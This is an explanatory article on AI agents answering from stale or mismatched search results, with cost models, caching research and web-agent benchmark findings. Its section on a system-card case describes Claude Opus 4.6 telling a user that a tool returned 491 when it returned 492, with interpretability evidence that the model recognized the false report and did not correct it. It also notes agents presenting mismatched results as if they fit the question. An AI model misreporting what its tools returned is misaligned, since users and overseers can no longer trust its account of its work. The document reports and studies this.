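# How AI agents answer from stale or mismatched search results instead of searching again

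## How a search result becomes an answer, and where the error enters

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling outside programs, known as tools, and reading what they return before it answers. A tool may search the web or look up information in a flight database, a calendar or a company's order records. Without tools, a language model can draw only on its training data and what the user has typed, so an agent needs them to report today's weather or next month's fares.

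The text a tool returns normally stays in the model's context as the conversation continues. The model can answer from it again, and often should. But the text may not fit the new question, either because it is out of date or because the agent fetched it for a different day, city or software version. If the agent answers from it anyway, the user receives a wrong answer that looks well sourced because the information came from a real search.

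### The agent loop

The model never runs a search itself. In the arrangement that Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out for the Claude models, the developer of an application specifies which operations are available, the model writes a request for one of them, and ordinary software carries the request out. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for the GPT models. One run goes like this:

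1. The user asks a question. The application sends it to the model along with a list of tools and the arguments each tool takes.
2. The model either answers at once or writes a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a place or a date.
3. The application runs the call and receives a tool output.
4. The application sends everything back to the model: the question, the call and the output. All the text that the model can read at this point is its context.
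5. The model either writes another call, and the cycle repeats, or writes its final answer.

A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls, outputs and answer. With some tools, the user's application receives little of this record during the run. For example, Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, where the model may search several times before the application receives a response.

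A question usually sets conditions, such as the date, place, version or person it is about. The model has to copy these conditions into the arguments of the search call, and nothing in the basic loop checks that it copied them correctly. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes a call conform to the developer's declared format, but a correctly formatted call can still contain the wrong date.

The model also decides whether to search again, and the guidance can support either choice. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current prices, and answers directly when a request asks for analysis of content already in the conversation. A follow-up question about a ten-minute-old list of fares fits both descriptions.

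### What a tool output leaves out

The model can choose well only if its context shows what a tool output refers to and when the tool produced it. Many outputs include neither fact. In OpenAI's teaching example, a weather tool receives the location Paris and returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C. The model then answers, "The weather in Paris today is 25C." The output contains no city or date. "Paris" comes from the earlier call, and "today" is accurate only because the call has just happened. An identifier links the output to its call, but OpenAI lets the developer decide the rest of the format, including whether to add a date.

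The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, includes a similar example (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A weather tool returns text headed "Current weather in New York", with a temperature and the conditions. The output names the place but has no clock time, and the weather will still be labeled "current" if the model rereads the text six hours later.

Web search results carry more detail. Each result from Anthropic's search tool includes the page's address, title and content, and a field for when the site was last updated, but not the time of the search. The query is in a separate, earlier block. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which reads a single page in full, includes a timestamp for the retrieval in its output. But Anthropic warns that the tool keeps copies of pages to save repeated requests, so the text may not be the latest version.

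The Model Context Protocol addresses freshness for some kinds of data. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, proposed that servers specify how many milliseconds a client program may treat a response as fresh, much as web servers already do for browsers, and the protocol adopted the idea. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* lists the responses that carry this hint, which include the catalogue of available tools and the contents of stored resources but not the results of tool calls. In the protocol's sample exchange, the server marks one response as fresh for five minutes but sets no such limit on the New York temperature, which is the result of a tool call.

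When an output lacks its date or its condition, the model must work them out from earlier text, which may well contain the information. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of how to trace an agent's evidence, recommends a single chain linking each output to the tool and arguments that produced it and the later steps that used it. A trajectory often holds the pieces of that chain, but they are scattered over several messages, and the model has to join them each time.

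Elapsed time is harder to recover because ordinary conversations may not record it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) argue that agents by default treat their context as if nothing in the world had changed between messages. To test whether models could account for elapsed time, the researchers first had to add timestamps to the messages.

### An invented example: flights on 14 March

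Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 14 March. The agent has a search tool that takes an origin, a destination and a date. It enters the cities correctly but drops a digit from the date and writes 4 March. The tool works correctly and returns three departures: 07:40 for €118, 12:15 for €96 and 18:05 for €143. The results don't include dates, so the agent's context now contains a question about 14 March, a search for 4 March, and a list of fares that could be for either day.

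The agent may never notice the mismatch. It picks the lowest fare and writes that the cheapest flight on 14 March leaves at 12:15 and costs €96. The date comes from the user's question and the fare from the tool output, but that fare is not for that date. The user can't see the error unless the application displays the arguments of the tool call.

The agent may also notice the mismatch and relabel the old results anyway. It notes in its reasoning that the search ran for 4 March, but presents the fares as fares for 14 March, perhaps assuming that ten days make little difference. The user reads the same sentence as before, but the fault is different because this agent found the discrepancy and did not act on it. If it had told the user that the fares were for 4 March and that it had not checked the 14th, the answer would have been incomplete but true.

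In the successful case, the agent notices the problem and re-queries, meaning it calls the tool again before answering, either with corrected arguments or to get a fresh value. Here, the search for 14 March returns only two departures, 07:40 for €171 and 18:05 for €134, and the agent recommends the evening flight. The first list is still in the context, so the agent has to make sure it takes the fare from the second.

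An agent can make this error and still give a correct answer by chance. If the 12:15 flight ran on both days at €96, and nothing on the 14th was cheaper, the agent that never noticed the date mismatch would have been right. A grader who looked only at the answer would pass it.

### When the user changes the date

Now suppose the user did ask about 4 March at first. The agent searches for that date and lists the three fares. Then the user writes that the trip has moved to the 14th. The search contained no mistake, but its results no longer fit the question. The agent has to keep Lisbon and Vienna from the earlier messages, replace the date, and recognize that the new date needs a new search.

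Even systems that only retrieve items have difficulty keeping some conditions while replacing others. *TRIAD* (2026) compared requests made in one message with the same requests spread over a conversation. Ranking accuracy was lower for the spread-out version in 39 of 40 comparisons, and most of the loss came from conversations in which the user revised something. In each of 22 comparisons, systems that saw only the last message did worse than systems that saw all of them. A message such as "Make it the 14th" can't be understood without the earlier one that named the cities. But the earlier messages also contained conditions the user had since replaced, and these could interfere with the ranking.

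*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate websites while the user's goal changes. Its running example is also a flight search, in which the user adds or replaces a requirement after the first results appear. Only some of these changes require a new search. If the user adds "nonstop only" and the list already shows the number of stops, the agent can filter the list. If the user changes the date, the agent has to search again because the list only has flights for the old date.

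The researchers tested five models from 2026 on the benchmark's 181 tasks. A judging model checked the agents' behaviour immediately after each revision and found that they adjusted appropriately about 67 to 69% of the time, depending on the model tested. The best model met every requirement in 43.1% of tasks. These figures cover all kinds of failure, including failures on requirements that never changed and on revisions that an agent never reached, so they don't measure how often agents reuse old results. They do give reason to doubt that an agent will reliably follow a change of plan.

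Long conversations might cause errors even when the user changes nothing. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) can separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of a user's revision. Its 414 source tasks include tool calls in which the user revises an argument during the dialogue, and a matched neutral version adds two clarifying questions without proposing any change.

### Stale and mismatched outputs

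The flight example involves a mismatched output, which is a tool output that the agent fetched under a different condition from the one in the question. A stale output was right for the question when the agent fetched it, but the facts have since changed. Suppose that in the morning the agent correctly searched for flights on 14 March and found the evening flight at €134. That night the user asks whether the fare is still available, and the agent says yes based on the morning's list. If the airline has since raised the price, the agent has answered from a stale output.

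Let *f*(*x*, *t*) be what a tool returns for arguments *x* at time *t*. The agent called the tool at time *t*₀ and holds the result, *f*(*x*, *t*₀). At a later time *t*₁, it must answer a question whose conditions require the arguments *x*\*.

- The output is mismatched if *x* differs from *x*\* in a way that matters to the answer.
- The output is stale if *x* equals *x*\* but *f*(*x*, *t*₁) no longer equals *f*(*x*, *t*₀).

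Under these definitions, an output cannot be both stale and mismatched for the same question. Fares retrieved last week for the wrong day count as mismatched, even if the airline has since changed them.

The model can often detect a mismatch by reading. In the 14 March case, it only has to compare two dates that are both in the context. It cannot detect staleness this way, because it would have to call the tool to learn *f*(*x*, *t*₁). It can only estimate how much time has passed and how quickly such values change. Age alone does not make an output stale. Cheng and colleagues give the radius of the Earth as an example of a value that an agent has no need to look up twice. Engineers often use "stale" differently. Under McCaffrey's rule, a response becomes stale when its time limit runs out, whether or not the underlying data have changed.

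*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term tool-result misbinding for a correct and unaltered result that an agent uses in a context where it is not valid. The categories include results about the wrong object and results that are out of date because circumstances have changed. In the opening example, an agent whose task is to cancel order 2941 receives a status report on order 1837 and cancels order 1837. The tool output is accurate both there and in the flight example, but a fault in the surrounding software delivers the wrong order report, whereas the flight agent fetched the wrong list itself.

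### Errors that look similar

When an agent gives a wrong fare, it may have reused an old or mismatched result, or it may not have searched at all. On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired asked several chatbots about the event that morning, shortly before 9 am Eastern time according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened. Wired attributed such errors to the cutoff date of the models' training data, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT.

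The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Live searches take computing power and time, and chatbot companies use automatic routing to choose which questions get one. Perplexity, which also wrongly denied the capture, told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to the Center, the question then received fewer computing resources. The cause remains uncertain because the Center's argument about ChatGPT is based on one repeated question and the companies do not disclose how their routing works. If the Center is right, ChatGPT's false denial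 came from old training data, and the model had no earlier search result to misuse.

An agent can also invent a value that no tool returned, for instance after a failed call. If the flight agent had quoted €105, a fare that appears nowhere in its trajectory, the dates of its searches would not explain the error.

The source may also be wrong. Suppose the agent searches for fares on 14 March and gets an up-to-date listing for that date, but the listing has a misprinted fare. The search arguments and the timing are both right, and repeating the call would return the same misprint, so the agent would need another source.

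Stored copies of web pages make this last boundary less clear. In Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a developer describes asking Claude about size limits in the workplace chat program Slack. Claude gave outdated figures, cited the correct official page, and repeated the figures each time the developer told it to check again. The developer thinks the fetch tool most likely kept returning an old copy. If so, the text was already out of date when it entered the context, and searching again cannot correct the answer if Claude reads the same copy.

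## When reusing an old result is reasonable

An agent that searched again before every answer would be slow and expensive, and many of its searches would return what it already had. Whether a new search is worth the time and money depends on how likely the old result is to be wrong and how much a wrong answer would matter. If the result's only problem is its age, these factors determine how old it can be and still be reused. A result for the wrong date or place may be unusable even if it is new.

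### The re-query threshold

Suppose a fact changes at random, *r* times an hour on average, and is equally likely to change at any moment. If we divide the *t* hours since the search into *n* short intervals, the chance of a change in any one interval is about *rt*/*n*, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals shrink, this approaches exp(−*rt*), so the chance that the fact has changed is 1 − exp(−*rt*).

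Let *L* be the loss from a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a search that returns the truth. Answering from the old result has an expected loss of *L*(1 − exp(−*rt*)), so the agent should re-query when

*L*(1 − exp(−*rt*)) > *c*,

which is true once the result is older than

*t* = −ln(1 − *c*/*L*) / *r*.

If the loss from searching, *c*, is as large as the loss from a wrong answer, *L*, the agent should never search again. If *c* is much smaller than *L*, the agent should search again once the result's age reaches about *c*/(*rL*), where *r* is the rate at which the answer changes. This age is *c*/*L* times the average time between changes.

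If *L* = 100 and *c* = 0.5, the threshold is about 3 minutes for a fare that changes every 10 hours on average (*r* = 0.1), and about 5 hours for a fact that changes every 1,000 hours.

These numbers are plausible if the unit is a US cent. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a web search at about $5 per thousand calls, or half a cent each, and the delay at 0.7 to 2 seconds. *L* = 100 then means a wrong answer costs a dollar. If a wrong fare would cost the traveler $40, the threshold falls to about 4.5 seconds. On price alone, an agent helping someone buy a ticket should nearly always search again. The user's waiting time adds to *c* and is harder to price. Some experimenters have instead asked people when an agent should search again.

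Reuse saves more when many users ask the same questions. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) tested a store of recent search results on records from a question-answering service. Keeping results for ten minutes eliminated 35.2% of redundant searches and saved 27 hours of search time, 19.3% of the total. But with *L* = 100 and *c* = 0.5, a ten-minute limit is short enough only for facts that change less than about once every 33 hours.

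Estimating *r* requires measuring how quickly real information changes. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, collected web results for about 8,000 queries and fetched the pages again at intervals of up to seven days. They estimated a half-life for each kind of fact, the age at which a result has a 50% chance of having changed. Their system, FreshCache, reuses a finished answer only while its estimated chance of being stale is at most 10%, and it assumes answers go stale 1.5 times as fast as pages. The last two columns of the table follow from those half-lives.

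| Kind of fact | Half-life | Threshold with *L* = 100, *c* = 0.5 | FreshCache's limit for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 1.3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Financial and news facts | 15 hours | 6.5 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 2.8 hours | 1.6 days |
| Historical facts and definitions | 22 days | 3.8 hours | 2.2 days |

FreshCache's limits are longer mainly because a 10% risk is acceptable only if a wrong answer is no worse than having to run ten searches. All the half-lives are probably too short for deciding when to reuse a result, because they count any change to a page's main text. A small language model classified only 34.3% of 396 such changes as making a stored answer wrong. The 22 days for historical facts presumably reflect page edits more than changes in what is known.

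### Why a mismatched result is different

Now suppose the agent searched under one condition but the question is about another. Let *q* be the chance that the answer differs between the two. Reusing the old result has an expected loss of *qL*, so the agent should search again when *qL* exceeds *c*. With the same *L* and *c* as before, the threshold is *q* = 0.5%.

To apply this rule, the agent has to know which conditions affect the answer. The rule does not use the result's age. Fares for 4 March are a poor guide to fares for 14 March even if the search finished a second ago, yet a five-minute freshness limit would allow the agent to reuse them. An airline's baggage allowance may depend on the ticket class but not on the day of travel, in which case a result for the wrong day will do. A museum's hours for one Tuesday probably hold for the next, but the chance of a public holiday is enough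 to push *q* above one in 200.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for stale results is much older than AI agents. Search engines keep copies of web pages and must decide when to revisit each one. Cho and Garcia-Molina derived the same expression for these copies in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* and tested it by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted curve. Daily visits could not show whether the model also fits pages that change several times a day, as fares may. The model is still the field's most standard assumption, according to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025).

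Changes often cluster, though. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites evidence that most web pages change during US working hours, from 5 am to 5 pm Pacific time on weekdays, which make up 60 of the week's 168 hours. If our fare changed only during those hours, with the same weekly average, its rate of change in them would be 2.8 times as high. The threshold would be about one minute on a weekday morning, and a result fetched on Friday night would still be current on Sunday. Replacing *rt* with the number of changes expected since the search accounts for this. For a scheduled change, such as a monthly unemployment release, the agent only needs to know whether the release has happened.

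A rate of change estimated over one time span can also fit another badly. When Mansoor and colleagues estimated rates from the first hour of changes and tested FreshCache at 24 hours, 3.3% of its reuses relied on pages that had changed, compared with 1.4% when they used the 24-hour data for both estimation and testing. They attribute the gap to a mixture of rapid short-term changes and slow drift. FreshCache still did better than a cache with a fixed time limit for each kind of fact, which relied on changed pages in 14.9% of reuses.

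The new search may also return a wrong result. If a fresh result is right with probability *a* and the stored one with probability *s*, the agent should search again when *L*(*a* − *s*) exceeds *c*. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent rule for agents that store the conclusions of earlier reasoning, with *c* measured in reasoning steps. Recalling a stored answer takes one step and working it out again takes *m*, so *c* is *m* − 1 and reuse is better when *s* > *a* − (*m* − 1)/*L*.

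How much this matters depends on the first result. Suppose searches are right 95% of the time, but someone has confirmed the original fare with the airline. The threshold for the fare that changes every 10 hours rises from 3 minutes to about 34 minutes, because a new search would replace a checked value with an unchecked one. If the original search was as fallible as the new one, the threshold stays close to 3 minutes. If both searches read the same outdated copy, as the Slack developer suspected, *a* equals *s* and repeating the call is never worthwhile.

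Search engines may be least reliable for the facts that change fastest. Cho and Garcia-Molina considered a crawler that can make only one visit a day and must choose between a page that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day. Visiting the slower page keeps its copy fresh for an expected quarter of a day, compared with one thirty-sixth of a day for the faster page, so the crawler should skip the faster page. An agent that needs a live fare would do better to query the airline's system than an index built on this principle.

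An agent might instead trust a stored answer because it has been right many times before, but this works badly when facts change. Zhou and colleagues tested agent memories that gain a point for each success and lose one for each failure, using questions about a database whose facts the researchers edited. About half of the outdated memories were still in use at the end. One memory had been right every time until an edit cut its accuracy to 37%. The point-counting systems would drop it only after it lost all the points it had earned before the edit, even though those points were no evidence about the new facts. They never dropped it and gave 2,427 outdated answers from it, compared with 29 for a method that gave failures more weight.

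### Cache keys

Ordinary software also reuses old results by storing them in a cache in case someone makes the same request again. Each result is stored under a key, which Zhai and colleagues build from the tool's name and all its arguments, such as weather, New York and 1 May 2024. A request for 2 May has a different key with no result stored under it, so the system calls the weather service. Their cache also gives each kind of result a time limit, with defaults of 60 seconds for real-time data, 5 minutes for computations and an hour for static knowledge. It doesn't store anything with a limit of 60 seconds or less, so live prices always require a new call.

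A cache uses a key to prevent mismatched results and a time limit to prevent stale ones. An agent's context has neither, so no lookup fails when the agent needs fares for 14 March but has only fares for 4 March.

A cache key can distinguish requests only by the details it records. If the agent asks for 4 March by mistake, the cache will correctly return the fares for 4 March. The key also doesn't help if the answer depends on something outside the arguments, such as which user is logged in. Relative dates are a particular problem because "yesterday" refers to a different date each day.

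*Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns questions about business data into structured keys, which are used to look up stored results. None of 1,395 controlled queries retrieved the wrong stored result. But in a separate test with deliberately ambiguous questions, the model had to interpret phrases such as "last month" without being told the current date, and it got only 2 of 12 right. The 10 wrong keys were all correctly formatted.

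### Caches that match by similarity

People rarely phrase a question the same way twice, so a cache that matches only exact wording misses many chances to reuse an answer. To catch paraphrases, a semantic cache converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the most similar one scores above a set threshold, the cache returns the answer stored for that question.

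A semantic cache returns a stored result when a new query's embedding is similar enough to an earlier one's. The queries "cheapest flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 14 March" and "cheapest flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 15 March" differ by one digit, and their embeddings are likely to be very close. If the similarity score passes the cache's threshold, someone asking about the 15th gets the stored fares for the 14th. When such a cache sits between an agent and its search tool, the agent can make a correct call and still receive a mismatched output, which it can't detect if the output doesn't include the flight date.

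Raising the similarity threshold doesn't solve the problem of invalid cache hits. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid cache hit as one where the stored answer fully satisfies the new question, including its constraints. Suppose the stored answer is about the 14th, and a loosely worded question about the 14th scores lower than a question about the 15th that nearly matches the original wording. Any threshold that accepts the question about the 14th will also accept the one about the 15th, which the stored answer doesn't satisfy.

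A cache can match a question to an old answer about a different time period. At PayPal, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that questions differing only in their time period often scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity (*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*). In *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026) built a cache for questions about industrial equipment and added a second model to judge each match. When someone asked for the cooling readings of two chillers in the first week of December 2020, the cache returned an answer about a different measurement, for one chiller, in June 2020. The judging model had scored the match at 0.97, above the required 0.92.

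Error rates vary widely with the questions and the design:

- In Merchant and colleagues' test of 80 queries, the cache reused an answer 36 times, and 9 of those reuses were wrong.
- *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ran a plain similarity cache on questions that require several facts. After the underlying documents changed, it answered 62.0% of queries from storage, and 35.0% of all queries got a wrong stored answer. The figure was 15.5% even for exact repeats. Nothing had changed in those cases, so the original answers were probably wrong.
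- Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, set limits on the share of queries that may receive a wrong stored answer. With a fixed threshold of 0.97, a cache exceeded the limit by as much as ten times.

Stricter matching reduces errors but also greatly reduces how often stored answers are reused. In *TweakLLM* (2025), a threshold of 0.97 made 97% of matches correct, but the cache found only about a fifth of the available matches. Cui and colleagues also tested vCache, which learns a separate rule for each stored answer. It stayed within the error limit in 14 of 15 tests. On web searches with a 1% error limit, however, it answered only 3.5% of queries from storage, compared with 23.2% for the fixed threshold.

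Checking the conditions separately looks more promising. Rathore and colleagues use similarity only to find candidates, then check that details such as the region, time period and type of question match. Their cache correctly reused 47 of 54 answers and reused none for the 146 questions that needed a different answer. They chose those 146 questions to fool a similarity cache, and all of them would have passed on similarity alone, so the result doesn't give an error rate for ordinary use. Merchant and colleagues propose a similar fix, with cache keys that specify the equipment, sensor and time window.

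### Between checking a fact and acting on it

An agent that books a flight checks the fare and then buys the ticket, and the fare can change in between. Computer security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 agent tasks in banking, travel and office work that required at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since.

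The gap between calls averaged 1.7 seconds in the setting that was timed. If a fare changes at random, on average every 10 hours, the chance that it changes during that gap is about one in 21,000. But an attacker can time a change to fall within the gap, for instance by replacing a file just after the agent inspects it. The gap also grows if the agent stops to ask for approval. If the user takes 40 minutes to reply, the chance that the fare has changed is about 6%, and the user may be left with a nonrefundable ticket.

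Lilienthal and Hong cut the gap to 0.07 seconds by combining the two calls into one operation. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

Agents that operate websites face the same problem, since a page can change after the agent has decided where to click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that researchers found this problem in ten open-source browser agents. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) notes that a button may stay in the same place while the value beside it changes. It recommends comparing the page with the earlier version immediately before each action, and pausing to tell the user if something relevant is different. For a purchase, the agent would need to make that comparison after the user approves, because the page could change while the agent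 waits for a reply.

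## Errors observed in web agents, travel planning and developers' reports

On live websites, agents often set the wrong date, place or price range on a search form, then report the results as if they answered the user's question. Researchers have recorded such errors without tampering with any tool, and Anthropic has published similar cases from its own engineers' daily work.

### Searches on live websites

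In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks across 136 websites. At the time, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. To show how easy WebVoyager was, the researchers built a simple agent that ran one Google search and opened a result. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web.

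The new tasks often combine several conditions, as in finding dermatologists who are within 10 miles of a New York zip code and accept a particular insurance plan. The researchers had to choose tasks carefully because websites change. They sampled 650 tasks from a collection published in 2023 and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions.

Each agent started on the relevant website and was told not to use Google. At least two people judged each run from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. Operator, an OpenAI agent that controlled a browser, completed 61.3% of tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four agents completed between 28% and 31%. The average success rate across the six agents was 31.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took a person six to ten steps than on tasks that took at most five.

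These agents are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are outdated. But the DynaRev results showed that web agents from 2026 still miss requirements.

The error analysis is more useful today than the scores. Xue and colleagues found that 57.7% of Operator's errors were filter and sorting errors, in which the agent set the wrong filter or sort order or left one out. It often overlooked limits on numbers and times, or entered the wrong range. Navigation errors made up another 19.6%. Operator failed 38.7% of tasks, so filter and sorting errors probably affected about a fifth of its runs.

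### Results that are too broad, too narrow or unsorted

In one task, a user asked for used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012, with the most expensive first. Operator set the filter to 2001 to 2012. The error resembles the wrong date in the flight example, but it is easier to repair because the filter still covers all the years the user wanted.

- If *S* contains all of *Q*, the agent can remove the extra items without searching again. If the most expensive item in *S* meets the conditions, it is also the most expensive item in *Q*.
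- If *S* leaves out part of *Q*, the agent can't tell what is missing, so it has to search again.

Operator's search covered every car the user wanted, plus some from 2001 to 2003. Car listings normally show the model year, so the agent could have dropped the older cars. If the search had covered 2006 to 2012 instead, the agent would have needed to search again.

Some errors come from the website's controls. When the user wanted United or American flights from London to New York that arrived between 8 and 11 pm, Operator failed to set the site's time slider correctly. An agent that calls a flight tool directly can write the hours as text, but an agent using this kind of website has to drag a slider and then check where it stopped.

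Operator did sometimes make such checks. In a search for black blazers in size M, it clicked blue by mistake, noticed the wrong color and corrected the filter. The researchers consider this habit of rechecking one of Operator's main advantages. But Operator was slow. Its successful runs took 2.6 times as many steps as a person needed, and a difficult task could take 44 minutes. The other agents took about as many steps as a person on the tasks they completed, though their difference from Operator may be partly because they completed fewer of the long tasks.

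A user asked Browser Use, an open-source agent, for Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. It described its results as near Kentwood, but they included a 2017 Honda Civic in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and a 2022 Civic in Murrieta, California. Unlike the traveler in the flight example, this user could catch the error, because the answer gave each car's location.

In another task, the user wanted the most recent full-time medical health and safety jobs that required one to three years' experience. Browser Use presented a job as the most recent without sorting the list by date. The job may have been the newest, but the agent had no evidence for that. An agent can check whether a job is full-time from its listing alone, but it has to sort the list or compare every date to know that no newer job exists.

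Xue and colleagues classify both errors as hallucinations, but the cars and the job were real, so the cases are closer to mismatched outputs than to invented values.

Some agents also relied too much on keyword searches. When the user wanted the cheapest 27-to-32-inch Samsung or LG monitor with a 4K IPS display, three agents each ran a single loosely worded query. A website's search may match only some of the words in a query, and the results page may not show which conditions the search applied.

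Taking more steps didn't necessarily correct these errors. Repeating a search with the same wrong filter, for example, returns the same wrong list. Browser Use, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator took nearly twice as many steps in failed runs as in successful ones, mainly because they repeated actions or ran into unexpected pop-up windows.

### Travel planning with reliable tools

Websites are awkward to operate, so when an agent fails on one, it can be hard to tell whether it handled the page badly or chose the wrong search. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the difficulty of operating websites by giving agents 18 tools that return clean, structured data. The agents planned trips to 20 US national parks from a database of more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers. Of the 281 tasks, 142 involved only a hotel, 69 involved a hotel and flights, and 70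 involved a hotel, flights and a park permit.

GPT-5 played the user and gave the agent firm requirements, such as a budget or an arrival date, and a goal, such as the lowest total price. The database never changed, so the researchers could list every plan that met the requirements and rank the agent's plan among them. The commercial models found a plan that met every requirement 70 to 90% of the time. They found one near the top of the ranking only 20 to 60% of the time, even though users had asked for the best plan.

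Calls that failed to run can't explain this gap. Only 0.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's tool calls failed because of a made-up tool name or an invalid argument, compared with 1.45% for GPT-5 and 12% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. These figures count only calls that the software couldn't execute, so they leave out searches that ran with the wrong date.

To see how agents chose their searches, the researchers acted as the user and asked for the cheapest five-day trip for one person from New York's JFK airport to Yellowstone, at any time in August 2025, for no more than $2,200. GPT-5 checked a calendar, chose departures from Tuesday to Friday because it expected lower prices, and sampled dates in early, middle and late August. Midweek trips were cheaper on average in the database. Claude Sonnet 4 searched only two dates, 5 and 12 August, and gave no reason for its choice.

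A five-day trip within August can start on any of 27 days, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked about 7% of them. If every start date were equally likely to be the cheapest, it had about a 7% chance of checking the cheapest one. Even if all the fares it found were accurate, they would not support a claim about the whole month. GPT-5 also left most dates unchecked, but it told the user that it was targeting weekdays and sampling across August, so the user could ask for other dates.

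Claude Sonnet 4 also combined a flight and a hotel stay whose dates didn't match. The user had left the dates open, so each result could satisfy the request on its own. The hotel search needed a specific date only once the agent had chosen a flight. A program that compared each search only with the user's message would miss this error, because the conflict is between two tool outputs.

This comparison of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 is a single case study, and both models are from 2025. The full benchmark gives broader evidence that agents search too little. Models that ran more distinct searches generally found more offers and better plans, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of near-best plans fell in the rare cases when it made more than 30 distinct calls.

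That fall may partly reflect harder tasks, which need more searches. But when the same model could write programs to run its searches, it often made more than 30 calls and still did well. Its share of plans in the top 10% rose from 57% to 66%. A program can store each fare with its date and sort the list, whereas a model without one has to find and compare the fares in its context.

Qin and colleagues found that agents did worse when users took more messages to reveal all their requirements, which fits the TRIAD results. They also compared trusting users with suspicious ones, who told the agent to double-check its work. Without new information from the user, double-checking didn't significantly improve the plans of any model tested. In the flight example, asking "Are you sure?" would help only if it led the agent to compare the two dates or run another search.

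Some failures may have started with the simulated user. Human reviewers found factual errors in 6.1% of the 198 simulated-user messages they read. COMPASS is better evidence about incomplete searches than about old results, because its database is fixed and can't go stale, and its published scores don't separate wrong dates from other missed requirements.

### When the answer contradicts the tool

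In the cases so far, agents answered with real search results that were for another question. Anthropic described a different error in Claude Opus 4.6's system card, a report it publishes with each major release. In this case, testers had deliberately set a tool to return a wrong answer, and the model gave the answer it expected and said that the tool had returned it.

The task was a math problem whose correct answer was 491. The tool returned 492, but Claude told the user that the tool had returned 491. In automated tests in other settings, when a tool gave an inaccurate or surprising result, the model had also typically claimed to have received the more expected one.

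An early look at the model's internal activity found signs of concepts related to software bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether Claude had meant to mislead. They used an attribution graph, which traces how features inside the model, each standing for some concept, contribute to its next word. The graph showed two competing influences:

1. Attention to the tool output favored a number ending in 92.
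2. Attention to the user's question favored a number ending in 91, because the model had worked out its own answer while reading the question, before it called the tool.

The second influence was stronger. Anthropic concluded that the model wrote 491 because it drew on its earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive anyone.

After Claude had written 491, features related to deception and mistakes became active. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe such activity in words, which produced the description "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When they had the model write the user's next message, it wrote questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

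The false report therefore seems to have begun as an error. Anthropic believes that the model then recognized the discrepancy and interpreted its own behavior as misleading. If so, the model was dishonest in not correcting the statement. Anthropic's interpretation is less certain than the account of where 491 came from, because a feature associated with deception might respond to any false statement in the text, even if the model does not intend to mislead. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the behavior occurs and has no evidence that it leads to other kinds of deception.

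In this example, the user got the right number but a false explanation of where it came from. The same mechanism could produce a wrong answer if the tool were right and the model's own calculation were wrong. It might also affect an agent that has searched again, if the fare from the first search influences the answer more than the fare from the second. Anthropic didn't test either situation.

### Stale and mismatched results in engineering work

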